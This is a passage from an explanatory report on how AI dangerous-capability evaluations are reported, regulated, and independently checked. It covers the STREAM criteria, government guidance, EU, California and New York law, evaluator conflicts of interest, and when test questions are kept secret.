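| Interpretation | 5 | What result would have overturned the conclusion, and who disagreed with it |

No single test has to meet all 28, since some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to automatic ones.

The crossword developer that published only "48 per cent, below threshold" would score badly. To score full marks, it would have to give the number of puzzles and the uncertainty, describe its work on the prompt, and report results under other conditions, such as the 30 per cent from the first prompt. It would also have to disclose whether it set the 50 per cent threshold before the test and whether the March snapshot is the version on sale.

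The criterion on snapshots is lenient, however. A developer that tested only an earlier version must estimate how much the released version's capabilities differ, but no established method exists for this, so McCaslin and colleagues accept a brief description in words. OpenAI's statement that o1 changed only slightly after testing might therefore earn full credit without any measurement.

Developers must put all the information in one document. They get no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. This is stricter than it sounds, because developers often alter public benchmarks. For o3, OpenAI made the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures, open-ended so they would be harder. An outsider who ran the public version would have given the model a different and probably easier test.

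STREAM rates how well a test is reported and leaves readers to judge the quality of the test. A badly designed test can get full marks if the report gives readers enough detail to see its flaws. McCaslin and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a highly detailed report may not make replication possible, because the model version, harness or questions may be private. A report with a perfect score would greatly help a team planning to rebuild the test, but rerunning the original test requires materials that no public report contains.

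McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details are too sensitive to publish, the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

### Must another team be able to repeat the test?

Guidance from government bodies encourages repeatable tests, but all of it is voluntary.

| Document | Scope | On repeating a test |
|---|---|---|
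| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Detail helps, but replication may be impossible |
| CAISI's draft (NIST AI 800-2) | Automated benchmarks | Offers practices meant to support reproducibility |
| The international network's best-practice document | Automated tests that already exist | Evaluators should record every change to the protocol |
| Canada's guidance | All AI evaluations | Others should be able to replicate "where feasible" |

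CAISI issued its draft through its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and took comments until the end of March 2026. CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every aim of an evaluation, and it expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. Researchers at Princeton University praised the draft's structure in their comments and submitted their own findings on how reliable AI agents are.

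In its July 2026 document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who adjust a test between runs to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. For the crossword test, such a log would show every version of the prompt between the 30 and 62 per cent results, which is the information a second team lacks when its rebuild fails.

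The network's document does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, or trials that measure how much a model helps people. It says many of its practices also suit agent tests, and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. AISI's simulated networks and the laboratory trial with 153 novices therefore fall outside its scope, although much of the recent evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from such work.

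*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is the most explicit about repetition. Under it, evaluators should disclose enough for others to replicate, where feasible, "the evaluation or the methods it employs". Because of the "or", an evaluator can keep its questions secret, which prevents a rerun, and still follow the guidance by describing its methods well enough for someone else to write a similar test.

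The phrase "where feasible" lets the evaluator decide what is feasible. When the model is closed and the questions are secret, almost no evaluation can be rerun without the developer's cooperation, so a developer can withhold access and then be excused because a rerun is infeasible. The phrase would be harder to abuse if evaluators had to state what prevents repetition and list the outsiders who have seen the withheld material.

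### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union comes closest to imposing a legal duty to make tests repeatable. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. The international network notes that an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

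A test can be reproducible even if nobody has reproduced it. The crossword developer, for example, could archive its puzzles, weights and code but never let an outsider run them. The code of practice covers outside testing separately. Signatories should bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. Charnock and colleagues note that these evaluators should get "appropriate" access, a word that the code leaves largely undefined apart from a usual period of 20 working days. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator may be able to judge a test even when the public can't.

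California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure instead. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require that anyone be able to repeat a test, and a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

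California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to outside testing "as appropriate" can hardly break that promise, unlike one that commits to outside replication of every biological test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found discretionary wording like "as appropriate" throughout the frameworks and says it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

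The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. California's law has no replication clause, so New York's probably did not survive. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

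Even the original clause would only have required developers to keep the records. Anyone given access by the developer or a court could have used them to rerun the evaluation, but the clause gave outsiders no right to do so.

According to GovAI, Illinois's 2026 law SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. Because the law is so recent and the audits are annual, the first ones may not have taken place by December 2026.

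A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, which a developer can do even if its test results are wrong. Suppose the crossword developer's framework promises a test on 25 unseen puzzles before every release. An auditor can confirm that the test took place, that nobody had seen the puzzles and that the right executive signed the result. The developer would still pass the audit if its scoring program rejected correct answers with hyphens. Framework scores for outside auditing and outside replication can differ widely. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for involving outside auditors and zero for outside replication of its risk assessments.

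In September 2026, six technology companies also signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

As of December 2026, the EU's Act requires developers to assess severe risks, and California's law requires them to publish some information about their assessments. Of the two laws and the European code, only the code is known to require reproducible tests, and developers can decline to sign it.

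### Independent evaluators and independent evidence

Much of the debate about outside testing concerns the evaluators' institutional independence: who pays them, whether they can publish an unwelcome result, and whether they would lose future access if they did. This is separate from whether two results could share the same error.

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims and add "robust methodological independence". *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies despite claiming to be, and that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from the companies.

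Funding is part of the concern. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the outside evaluators that help test their models. Most of the other visible funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Even an evaluator that takes no payment has a reason to avoid offending a developer if it depends on that developer for access. A commenter on Buck's post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* compares this to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which stayed quiet about Enron's fraud because, in the commenter's view, Enron was too big a client to lose.

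How much damage can such pressure do to a test result? In the earlier example, a first negative result lowered the probability of a dangerous capability from 0.30 to 0.097. Now imagine two possible second teams:

- An unpaid team with no ties to the developer borrows so much of the first test that its result copies the first with probability 0.75. Its negative result lowers the probability only to 0.083.
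- A team on the developer's payroll writes its own puzzles and scorer, but has a 20 per cent chance of reporting a negative whatever it finds. Its negative result lowers the probability to 0.044.

The paid team is much more informative. It would have to ignore its own findings three times out of four to be as uninformative as the unpaid team. Its bias doesn't weaken a positive result, because the bias only pushes it towards negatives. These numbers are as artificial as the earlier ones, and a reader rarely knows how biased an evaluator is. But they suggest that reusing test materials can do more harm than a moderate conflict of interest.

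Epoch AI had a financial tie to OpenAI, which commissioned FrontierMath problems, yet it published a much lower score for the public o3 than OpenAI had claimed. Its test could contradict OpenAI's claim because Epoch used its own harness and the released model.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but its review of the gpt-oss-120b tests was not fully independent. The review relied partly on OpenAI's account of the tests, so an error OpenAI didn't report could easily have passed into it. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

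AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard for third-party evaluations, addresses institutional independence. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's conditions cover model access, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal (when an evaluator should step aside). ISED's milder guidance is that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer, so that readers can judge possible bias and decide whether they need a further test. Disclosure is easier to achieve, but readers still have to guess how much a declared conflict affected the result. Neither approach prevents an evaluator from reusing the developer's questions.

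*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes government-funded testing institutes, legally protected from the interests of the companies whose systems they test, and compares them with the bodies that maintain measurement standards. The institutes would have no commercial client, but governments have interests of their own because they buy AI systems and want their national companies to succeed. The commenter who raised Enron doubted that governments were "clean" either.

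Outsiders who have no agreement with a developer may be barred from testing its models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* reports that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service, or suspend researchers who report flaws. It recommends a legal safe harbour for research in good faith. This would help most with new tests on released models, since it wouldn't give anyone access to an unreleased snapshot or a secret question set.

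*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The Belfer Center's researchers made a similar comparison and want formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. Some of these procedures would improve the evidence as well as the institutions. For example, if each repair had to be documented, a second team would know whether the model had changed since the first team tested it.

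### Secrecy that protects tests and secrecy that protects developers

Secrecy is most justified when an evaluator hides its questions from the developer. ISED argues that releasing even part of a test is risky, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. It concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the questions will reduce contamination substantially. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that takes this approach, testing models on data they could not have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

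A hidden portion can also reveal contamination in the public portion. Suppose a crossword setter divides 250 puzzles at random, publishes 200 and keeps 50 hidden. A later model solves 80 per cent of the published puzzles and 60 per cent of the hidden ones. The difference is 20 ± 15 percentage points, which is fair evidence that the published puzzles leaked into training. If the setter had kept only 20 hidden, the interval would be 20 ± 22, and the same gap could be due to chance.

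The case for openness is strongest when a developer hides its methods from everyone else. As warnings from other industries, McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. They do not accuse any AI company of the same conduct.

The Volkswagen case supports arguments for both secrecy and disclosure. The official laboratory procedure was public, and the cars' software detected it and cut emissions while it ran. A more secret test would have been harder to cheat. But the software was secret too, and anyone who repeated the laboratory test would have confirmed the false result. Engineers exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving the same car models on ordinary roads with portable instruments, which is equivalent to running a new AI evaluation with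 a different harness.

Secrecy about questions and methods therefore needs different rules for each. The public loses fairly little from hidden questions if it can see how the outsider wrote and checked them. But withholding the number of runs, the model version or the disqualified successes seems to protect only the developer. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough, so the effort of disclosure is also a weak reason for withholding these details.

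Marking schemes for biological tests are harder to disclose, because publishing them can be hazardous, but a bad one can invalidate the result. ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer. The public would be told how the evaluator created and validated the questions, perhaps with harmless invented examples, while trusted specialists could read the real questions.

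How much readers can learn from the specialists' check depends on what the specialists then publish. A statement that they have seen the marking scheme shows only that one exists. If they report, for example, that two virologists used it to mark 50 answers without seeing the developer's marks, and agreed on 46, readers can weigh that result, and nothing about the answers is revealed.
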